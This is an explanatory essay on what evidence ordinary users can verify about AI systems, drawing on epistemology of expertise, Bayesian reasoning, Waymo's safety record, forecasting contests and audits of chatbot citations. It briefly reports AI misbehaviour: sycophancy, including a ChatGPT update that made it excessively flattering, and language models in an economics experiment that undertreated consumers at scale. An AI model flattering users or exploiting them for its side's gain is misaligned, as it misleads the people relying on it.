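# What evidence about an AI system an ordinary user can verify

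## The problem of judging a system one cannot inspect

People without technical training who use an AI system have to decide how far to rely on it, nearly always without being able to inspect the model, its training or the company that runs it. They go by how the answers read, whether earlier answers turned out to be right, and what other people and institutions report. An *ordinary user* is anyone who lacks the skill, access or time to test a system as a specialist would. A cardiologist is an ordinary user when asking a chatbot about tax law.

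A man who has just started taking a blood-pressure tablet asks a chatbot whether he can take an over-the-counter painkiller with it. He can see the answer, its length and tone, perhaps some links, a line advising him to consult a doctor, and the company's name. He may remember how well the chatbot answered earlier questions, and he may have seen an advertisement that mentions a high ranking or a seal of approval. He cannot see what texts the model was trained on, which version is answering, what instructions the operator placed ahead of his question, how often the model gets drug interactions wrong, or what happens to his question on the company's servers.

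A *cue* is anything a user notices about a system and takes as a sign of how far to trust it. The man can follow up some cues. He can open a link, or look for his tablet in the list of interactions on the painkiller's leaflet. Reading the list is a *direct check* of what the leaflet says, because he can complete it without taking anyone's word for the result. The check does not establish whether the leaflet is correct. He accepts its accuracy because a manufacturer and a regulator vouch for it, and accepting a claim on such grounds is *deference*.

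### What a layperson can tell about an expert

Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. The philosopher Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a belief, without having or even understanding the expert's reasons. A patient in this position knows something about the doctor rather than about the medicine. Hardwig acknowledged that a layperson can test very little. The right questions will expose a few quacks, "but only the more obvious ones", and a patient who suspects a doctor of incompetence would generally need a doctor's knowledge to confirm it. If the patient asks a second doctor about the first, the patient must then rely on the second doctor too.

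Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* concludes that a patient should not read up on a problem and then make his own diagnosis. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes part of the argument, rejecting what it calls the "no-evidence thesis", the idea that someone who believes on another's word holds no evidence for the belief. Hardwig assumed that a layperson can usually find someone better informed, but granted that "rational deference becomes impossible" where nobody can tell who the experts are. For chatbots, this problem matters more than the dispute about evidence, because a user often does not know whether the system is excellent or poor at the kind of question being asked, and its prose reads much the same either way.

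Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, challenged Hardwig's (1991) description of the layperson's trust as "at least partially blind" and, later in the same paper, simply blind. Goldman asked whether novices, while remaining novices, can justifiably find one expert more credible than another. He distinguished *esoteric* statements, whose truth novices cannot assess, from *exoteric* ones, whose truth they can. He then examined five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Each has a counterpart in what users see of AI, though none applies fully.

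An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice, who cannot check most of the premises. The novice can still watch how experts handle objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, Goldman takes that as a fallible sign of superior knowledge. He puts much less weight on quickness and smoothness, because people can be coached in them. A chatbot's explanations and confident wording are evidence of this kind, but fluency indicates less about a chatbot's knowledge than about a person's. Someone who talks fluently about drug interactions has usually had to learn something about drugs, whereas a language model produces fluent text on any subject at about the same speed. Links are better evidence because they let the user check part of a claim by opening the page and seeing whether the sentence is there.

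Agreement among experts looks like strong evidence, and Goldman showed with some simple probability when it is worth nothing. Let H be the claim in dispute, say that the painkiller is safe. One expert X's belief in H should move the novice according to the ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false).

When a second expert Y concurs, the novice multiplies this by a further ratio:

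P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, the further ratio is 1, and the novice learns nothing from Y's agreement. The agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether H is true or false. A user who gets the same answer to the painkiller question from three chatbots should therefore ask how independently they reached it, since models that learned from the same web pages can share the same mistake. The result also applies to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If a chatbot would have agreed with the man whatever he believed, its agreement should not change his confidence.

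For AI systems, the equivalents of appraisals and credentials are public rankings, seals (an early example is the TRUSTe privacy mark on websites) and reports by outside evaluators, which are organisations separate from the developer that test or audit its systems. This evidence can go out of date faster than a doctor's medical degree, because a company can replace the model behind a product's name overnight, while a doctor will be much the same person next year.

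Goldman thought that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. He cited a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. With a chatbot, the interests that matter are those of the developer and the operator, and the conversation may not reveal them. Asking the chatbot about itself is a poor substitute. Grundmann makes this point about people in the chapter *Experts*, noting that it is little use asking supposed experts whether they are genuine, because false experts also say yes.

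Goldman rated track records as perhaps the novice's best source of evidence about experts, because a claim that only experts can assess at first may later become one that anyone can check. In 2000, hardly anyone could tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A novice can also watch an expert repair a machine and see whether it starts. Grundmann adds that many disciplines, including history and mathematics, make no such predictions, and that scientists confirm many other predictions in laboratories where no layperson could follow the result. With AI, updates can mean that last year's record belongs to a different system, and a user's few dozen successes put only a loose upper limit on the failure rate.

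The newest sort of evidence, *attestation*, doesn't fit anywhere on Goldman's list. It is a cryptographic statement, rooted in hardware, of which software a computer is running. The closest comparison in his article is a juror who finds out whether an eyewitness was really at the scene, which is useful to know, though the witness may still be wrong.

Philosophers disagree about how much all this helps. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use Goldman's criteria and that the criteria filter out some bad sources, but holds that they can only extend trust a person already has. In a lasting dispute such as that over climate change, the wrong side also has polished debaters, impressive credentials and stories about the other side's funding, and novices lack the expertise to tell real signs of reliability from imitations. Grundmann reaches a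 roughly similar conclusion, that laypeople have to start from trust in science as an institution and then look for agreement within it. Levy's argument is strongest where experts are in open conflict, so it applies less to the man with the painkiller, whose question a pharmacist could quickly settle. But imitation is still a problem for users of AI systems, because developers have a commercial reason to produce whatever signs users look for.

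### Advice that stays uncertain after use

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good*, such as stationery, before paying for it, and an *experience good*, such as a restaurant meal, after consuming it. They may never be able to judge a *credence good*. Car repair is the standard example. Levy points out that new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but give little evidence about whether the old ones needed replacing.

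Chatbot answers fall into all three classes. A user who can add up a few rows by hand can check whether a spreadsheet formula gives the right total. The painkiller answer remains a credence good. If the man takes both pills and feels fine, the advice may have been sound, he may have been lucky, or the harm may be slow to appear. If the chatbot advises against it and he complies, he never learns whether the warning was needed. So the track record, Goldman's best source, is thinnest for the questions people most want help with. The bill can also be a credence good. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the term to paid language-model services, where buyers can hardly verify quality or quantity, and calls for pricing schemes that give the seller no reason to cheat.

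Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested what happens when a language model acts as the expert in such a market. Each one-shot game had four consumers and four experts. Each consumer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and did not know which. The consumer could leave with 1.6 points or commit to an expert's treatment, which earned 10 points minus the price if it solved the problem. The expert saw the true problem and chose between a cheap treatment, which solved only small problems, and an expensive one, which solved both. Some markets had no rules, some let consumers verify which treatment they had received, and some made experts liable for solving the problem.

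Without liability, human consumers were generally less willing to approach a language model than a human expert. The exception was models that had data from earlier games between humans, in markets where consumers could verify the treatment. These models set sensible prices and drew more customers, but then undertreated them on a large scale, so consumers who relied on price chose the wrong seller. In further games, human experts could delegate their decisions to a model and choose its objective, such as self-interest or the good of both sides. Markets became far more efficient when consumers could see that objective, but the gain disappeared when it was hidden. These are stylised games without repeat customers, so sellers had no reputation to lose, and the results are more relevant to incentives than to the quality of medical advice. They suggest that consumers who cannot judge a treatment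 can still do well if someone enforces liability or honest disclosure. Erlei notes that outside the laboratory, disclosure may need regulation to be more than "cheap talk".

### When a cue is worth something

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which offers terms for describing how such errors arise. The model separates a system's *actual trustworthiness*, which nobody can observe directly, from its *perceived trustworthiness*, which a user infers from cues. The two match only if the cues are relevant, meaning that they vary with the quality in question, and available to the user, and if the user detects them and gives them the right weight. A human-like manner is not a relevant cue, because a designer can give one to any system, good or bad. The quality of the training data is relevant, but information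 about it is mostly unavailable to users.

In this model, actual trustworthiness also depends on the user. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises skin cancer with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a light-skinned user and a dark-skinned user both require 90%, the system meets that standard only for the first. This matters for deference because much of what reaches a user is a *secondary cue*, which is based on somebody else's assessment, such as a certificate or a colleague's recommendation. These cues save a great deal of work, but they reflect the standards of whoever made them, which may differ from the user's own.

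Relevance has an exact form, and it is Goldman's ratio again with a cue in place of an expert's belief. A cue is *informative* if trustworthy systems show it more often than untrustworthy ones do:

P(cue | trustworthy) > P(cue | untrustworthy).

Bayes' rule determines how far a cue should change a user's belief about a system. Suppose a user starts with a 50% belief that a chatbot is trustworthy on medicines, then sees a cue that 90% of good systems and 80% of bad ones show. The user's belief should rise to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If only 10% of bad systems show the cue, it should rise to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. A user who considers only whether good systems show the cue will miss this difference, because 90% of them do in both cases.

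When 90% of good systems and 80% of bad ones show a cue, its absence is stronger evidence than its presence. A user who is 50% confident that a system is good should drop to 33% if the cue is missing. The starting point also matters, so a user who thinks only one system in ten is trustworthy should be 50% confident after seeing the better cue, not 90%. A cue can also lose most of its value without looking any different. *Gaming* is producing a cue without having the quality it is meant to show. If gaming raises the share of bad systems with the better cue from 10% to 80%, users who start at 50% and still read the cue the old way will be 90% confident when they should be 53% confident.

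Users don't have these percentages, but they can make a rough comparison by asking whether a bad system would show the same thing. Even a good estimate describes the system as a whole, not a particular answer. As Schlicker and colleagues point out, someone who reads that a system errs in 5% of cases still has to decide whether this output is one of them. *Appropriate reliance* means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, and a user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones by a cue that is the same on every answer.

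### Cues that are expensive to produce

If gaming makes cues unreliable, it makes sense to look for cues that are hard to game. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) approaches this from the designer's side and calls a cue *warranted* when it meets three conditions. The first is truthfulness, which means the system's maker uses the cue without intent to deceive. The second is relevance, which means the cue reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, such as its ability, the benevolence of the intentions behind it, or the soundness of its process. The third is calibration, which means users' trust after seeing the cue matches the quality it reflects. Researchers can test calibration by making the system better or worse and checking whether users' trust rises or falls to match.

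A truthful and relevant cue can still lead users to trust an AI system more or less than they should. Liao and Sundar point to studies in which technically sound explanations of a system's output led people to trust it too much, apparently because they took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without weighing its content. They suggest that trust is more likely to be well calibrated when users have the ability and motivation to examine the cue properly, or when the cue does not trigger a poorly founded mental shortcut. An ordinary user in a hurry will often lack both the ability and the motivation.

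To address truthfulness, which depends on the maker's intentions, Liao and Sundar borrow from evolutionary theory. Animals have reason to bluff, so reliable signals tend to be those that an animal cannot produce without the quality being signalled. Liao and Sundar likewise want the AI industry to favour *expensive* cues, meaning those that a maker can present believably only by investing time, development or infrastructure. Their examples include comprehensive documentation, certification by established review boards and a record of good audits.

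The biological argument sets a stricter test than some of these examples meet. A signal separates good systems from bad ones when it is harder to produce for bad systems, and one that is equally expensive for everyone only shows which developers have money. A clean audit history meets this test if the auditor is competent and independent, because the developer of a bad system would have to fix it or corrupt the auditor to get one. Comprehensive documentation meets it less well, and since 2022 language models have made long, orderly documents very easy to write. Liao and Sundar warn that expensive cues risk marginalising smaller businesses. This also hurts users, because if small firms with sound products cannot pay for certification, fewer trustworthy systems are certified and the lack of a certificate becomes weaker evidence that a system is untrustworthy.

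An ordinary user can put four questions to any piece of evidence about an AI system, from a run of good answers to an auditor's report:

1. What can the user check unaided, and how much of the claim does that check cover?
2. What would it cost a developer, or anyone else, to produce the same evidence for a system that does not deserve it?
3. Does the evidence move people's trust in the right direction, up for good systems and down for bad ones?
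4. For whatever remains unchecked, which institution is the user relying on, and what does that institution stand to lose if it is wrong?

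## Track records: driverless taxis and a user's own trials

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the longest public track records of any AI system that ordinary people use. Track records are the kind of evidence Goldman rated highest. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Crashes are easier to score than a chatbot's answers because people need no expertise to see that an airbag has gone off.

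Passengers learn very little about a driverless taxi's safety from their own rides. Suppose a woman takes 100 rides of five miles each and nothing goes wrong. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles. An average human driver would therefore have about a 99.8% chance of completing those 500 miles without one. She would expect 100 uneventful rides from either an average driver or a much better one, so she can't tell from them which she has. To find out, she needs the whole fleet's record, which other people have to compile.

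### What the fleet's record consists of

By June 2026 Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
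| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

In the injury row, Waymo had 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. When Waymo (2026) announced the figures on 24 September, it counted at least one injured person for each crash avoided. The reduction was larger at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against a benchmark of 404, than in front-to-rear crashes, where it had 88 against a benchmark of 169.

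The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, under a 2021 order. The order covers every crash in which an airbag deploys or anyone alleges an injury. Waymo also requests the police reports for crashes with serious injuries. The mileage comes only from Waymo, which discloses it voluntarily.

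Building the human benchmark takes more judgement. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's own record counts its own vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's record with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet of average drivers look about 75% worse than average. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, nobody reports to the police.

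Insurance claims are a separate source of evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims involving Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the larger of its two studies, which covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles. Swiss Re did this work with Waymo, so it is only partly independent. However, the claims come from people seeking compensation, whom Waymo does not control.

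The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the reports that driverless-car companies filed with NHTSA against state databases of crashes involving human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers first removed hundreds of duplicates, then incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without any real crash. They read the remaining 736 reports and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the incidents to the police. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

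Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's own figure is 82%, but it covers a different period and was calculated using different methods.

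A company faking such a record would find it harder to hide an injury crash than to overstate its mileage. To hide the crash, it would have to break a federal order while the police, an insurer and the injured person all held evidence. Doubling the reported mileage would halve every crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial check because it compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars, which requires no mileage data. Inflated mileage would lower the rates for all crash types equally and leave the mix unchanged. The paper reports that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars, and that its results agree in direction with those of the mileage-based studies. This supports the pattern in Waymo's figures but cannot confirm the overall crash rate.

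An ordinary user can check a little of this directly. Waymo publishes spreadsheets of its crashes and mileage, with the report numbers that link each crash to NHTSA's database, so a patient user could calculate the crash rate and look up a few crashes. For the rest, users rely on the regulator and on researchers such as those at IIHS.

Crash records can also count against a company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared two driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the humans over about one million miles, while Cruise had a significantly higher one over about three-quarters of a million. A passenger could hardly have told from a few smooth rides that Cruise had the much worse record.

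### Objections to the comparison

Waymo may look safer partly because it picks easy roads. The local weighting corrects for some of this, and the comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the weighting can't correct for time of day because the official mileage estimates are annual averages. The resulting error could favour either Waymo or human drivers, depending on when the taxis are busiest.

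Waymo's injury crash rate would still be much lower than the human benchmark without the correction for unreported human crashes, which could be exaggerated to make human drivers look worse. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the correction multiplies the reported number by about 1.47. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% below that. The airbag figures include no correction and show an 82% reduction.

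Another problem, raised by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is that driverless taxis often travel empty, so a collision can injure fewer people. Waymo concedes that this explains part of the benefit, but replies that its injury figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Since the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes, empty cars probably account for little of the latter.

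Whether a careful driver would be safer in the taxi than driving herself is harder to answer, because the benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo says it would like to compare its cars with sober drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive, which is needed to calculate their crash rate. The nearest substitutes are the insurance comparison with newer vehicles and the San Francisco comparison with ride-hail drivers. Both favour Waymo, though the ride-hail comparison covers few miles.

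Results for individual cities also depend heavily on the method. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more, but the sample was small. The studies count different kinds of crash over different years, so both San Francisco figures can be correct. A passenger who sees either figure in an advertisement would need to know which crashes it covers.

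### Failures that crash rates miss

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo's cars, for example, were illegally passing school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights would drive on before the lights went out or the stop arm folded away. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software released on or after 20 August 2025.

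Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district then told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made updates to fix the problem. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after the company said the remedy was in place. Waymo's claim about school buses has held up much less well than its crash statistics, and it had no comparable outside data to support it.

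Waymo has also had trouble on freeways, where it began offering public rides in November 2025. It later recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes one incident, in which three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway driving elsewhere, and the following week it filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police officers directing traffic by hand.

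A recall is ambiguous evidence because it shows both that the system had a dangerous fault and that somebody found it and made the company respond. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, and by the time of the report every affected car had an interim remedy. Most AI products have no regulator that publishes their faults, so a chatbot's clean recall history is almost no evidence that it lacks them. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injuries on city streets still stands, but the recalls show that a system with a very good average can still fail repeatedly in a specific way. A parent whose child takes the school bus has good reason to care more about the failure than the average.

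### How much a run without failures proves

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for the result to be statistically meaningful. The same simple arithmetic about sample size applies to a chatbot.

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of occasions, and each occasion is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Unreliable systems rarely manage long runs, so an observer who has seen n successes and no failures can rule out any failure rate that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The limit is the rate at which

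(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For all but the smallest n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is a 95% upper limit. It means only that a system with a higher rate would have been unlikely to produce such a clean record, not that the true rate is probably near the limit or is 95% likely to be below it.

Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and its tables list each as a 100% reduction. But the evidence is strong in Los Angeles, marginal in Austin and weak in Atlanta, largely because Waymo drove different distances in each city. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles, so the upper limit on its crash rate is 3 ÷ 67.1, or about 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Austin, with 21.1 million miles, the limit is 0.14, just below the benchmark of 0.17.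 In Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, the limit is 0.35, above the benchmark of 0.22. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record there.

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the American fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse than that, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years.

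Waymo has now nearly covered that distance, but 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to nearly 580 million. Also, the American rate covers every kind of road, while Waymo's taxis have driven mainly on city streets. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so 271 million miles can support a firm conclusion about the two combined but not about deaths alone.

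### Thirty questions to a chatbot

Suppose the man with the blood-pressure tablet, from the previous section, tests his chatbot before relying on it, and it answers all 30 of his questions correctly. By the same formula, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A chatbot that got one answer in twenty wrong would pass his test 21% of the time. To get the limit below 1% he would need 299 correct answers in a row, and below 0.1% nearly 3,000. Few people would ask that many questions, and an error rate of one in a hundred is still uncomfortably high for a question about mixing medicines.

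Even the 9.5% limit holds only if the test questions resemble the question he cares about. Suppose two chatbots both answer 99.9% of easy questions correctly, but one gets 95% of hard questions about medicines right and the other gets 60%. Each has a 97% chance of answering 30 easy questions perfectly, so a perfect score should not change the man's view of which one he has. Asking 3,000 easy questions would tighten the limit on the error rate for easy questions but tell him no more about the hard one. Thirty variations on a single question are no better, since a chatbot that can answer one will probably get them all right.

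He will tend to ask easy questions, because he can score a trial only where he already knows the answer or can look it up. He wants the chatbot mainly for questions where he can't do either. If he marks answers by whether they sound right, he will count plausible mistakes as successes. If he notices a share d of the errors, the 9.5% limit from his 30 apparent successes covers only the errors he would notice, and the limit on all errors is 9.5% ÷ d. If he catches half of them, the true error rate could be as high as 19%, and if he catches one in five, it could be over 47%.

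People also extrapolate from a model's answers as they would from a person's. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people, after seeing what a model got right or wrong, changed their expectations of how it would do on other questions. The examples covered 79 tasks from standard tests of language models. People's inferences were consistent enough for software to predict, but they didn't match the pattern of the models' actual strengths. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

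This result fits ordinary experience with people. A pharmacist who can explain how two drugs interact can almost certainly read a dosage table, so one impressive answer justifies confidence in many simpler ones. A model's abilities may not go together in the same way. Impressive answers still make people more willing to use it, including on questions where they have misjudged its abilities. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the study's scores don't describe any chatbot now on sale. But the mismatch between what people expect and what models can do depends partly on how people reason, so better models would not automatically remove it. They may make fewer errors while giving users more reason to stop looking for them.

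Later experiments suggest that people also misjudge whether a system is getting better or worse. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) studied how giving feedback to a system affects people's trust in it. Participants reviewed the output of simulated systems whose accuracy stayed constant. When the task was finding objects in photographs, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, participants thought the system became less accurate over time. When the task was identifying the topic of a text, and feedback meant choosing the most relevant words, they thought the system improved. In the photograph task, people who corrected the system's boxes by hand also rated it as less accurate than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. These were short laboratory tasks and the systems were not chatbots, but the results give a user reason to distrust his general impression of a tool's recent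 performance. Writing down each answer and its score would help, at least for the questions he can score.

Updates make even a carefully kept tally less informative. If the company replaced the model after the man's twentieth question, only his last ten trials apply to the current chatbot, and the upper limit on its error rate rises from 9.5% to about 26%. The older answers are still some evidence if the new model resembles the old one, but he cannot judge how closely it does. An update can also introduce a new fault. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

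Waymo's record has the same weakness on a larger scale. The company pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group for a useful comparison. About 100 million of its 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026, so the total is weighted towards recent software. But pooling can hide problems in particular releases, like those that led to the school-bus recall after the fleet had already driven a very long way. Waymo says it tests every new release against set criteria before putting it on the road, but a passenger cannot check this.

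### Forecasts that events settle

Public forecasting contests avoid several of these difficulties. Entrants estimate how likely a future event is, and the organiser records the time of each forecast. Forecasts are marked once the outcome is known, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance, and entrants can't revise their forecasts afterwards. Everyone faces the same questions, so a forecaster can't build a good record by choosing easy ones.

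Contests also score how confident forecasters are. One common method is the Brier score, which Huang uses in *Track Records* in a form where 1 is perfect. The score is 1 minus the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance scores 0.91 if it doesn't happen and 0.51 if it does. Over many questions, forecasters score best by stating probabilities that match how often things happen.

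AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cup open to both people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, as AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won the cup before. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson (December 2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. Anyone still relying on that older result would badly underrate the bots, so an outdated track record can make people too distrustful as well as too trusting.

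Forging a time-stamped forecast would require the organiser's help or a breach of its systems. Selective publicity is much easier. If a developer enters 20 bots with no real skill, and each has a 5% chance of finishing near the top by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and the developer can advertise that one. A user who sees such a claim should ask how many bots the developer entered and whether the same one did well again.

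Huang's main result is that forecasters who learn from each other's records can end up less accurate. In her computer model, a group of scientists each toss a coin repeatedly to estimate how biased it is, and some handle the evidence more accurately than others. After every toss the model scores their predictions and shows everyone the results. In one version the scientists use only their own tosses, while in the other they also adopt, to varying degrees, the opinions of whoever has the best record so far. The second group ends up with less accurate beliefs, and a scientist's standing in it becomes a poorer guide to who is accurate. The scientists settle too early on the opinions of a few people who were ahead at the start.

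The model is highly simplified and concerns scientists, so it doesn't show that any real contest has gone wrong. But it does give a reason to check whether forecasters copy the early leaders or many bots run on the same underlying AI model, since either would mean that a leaderboard contains fewer independent records than names.

Forecasting records also take time to build up, since a question about August can't be settled until August, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. They also cover only questions that suit a contest. The man with the painkiller wants to know what two drugs will do in his own body, and no public event will settle that on a fixed date. A bot's high place in the Metaculus Cup is good evidence about its forecasts of public events. If he took it as evidence about his tablets, he would be extrapolating, much as Vafa and colleagues' participants did.

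## Links to sources in chatbot answers about the news

A link lets a user check an answer immediately, whereas a user can't check a forecast until the event happens. Links are the closest thing in a chatbot's output to evidence that a user can check without help. They work particularly well for questions about the news, because most of these concern something a reporter has already written down, such as an earthquake's death toll or a minister's remarks.

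To check a link fully, a user needs to find out whether it opens, whether the source exists, whether the page contains the claim, and whether the page is reliable. The first two steps need no expertise. If a link fails, the user can search for the headline, since the page may have moved. The third step mostly takes patience and knowledge of the language. Figures and direct quotations are the quickest to check, because the user can search the page for them with the browser. Only the fourth step regularly requires knowledge an ordinary user lacks, and most people rely on the publisher's reputation instead.

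In June 2025 the public broadcaster Radio France asked Google's assistant Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini replied that he allegedly had, and named a Radio France segment as its source. That segment was satire, and the link led instead to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information in the answer. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) records the case. Anyone who clicked the link would have seen within seconds that it did not lead to Radio France, but recognising the satire took some familiarity with French radio.

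### Two audits from 2025

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a report in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a test of eight AI search tools that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran in February 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied an excerpt from each article, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because they used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results.

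The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often.

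A user can spot a dead link by clicking it, but has to read the article to discover that a working link leads to the wrong one. The Tow Center tested whether the tools could identify the source of a pasted paragraph, which few people ask them to do, and it ran each query only once. Its error rates show how well the tools could trace a text in early 2025, but not how often ordinary news answers have bad links.

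In a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while accuracy problems affected 20%. A sourcing problem could be a page that didn't support the claim, a missing source, or an attribution that was wrong or impossible to verify.

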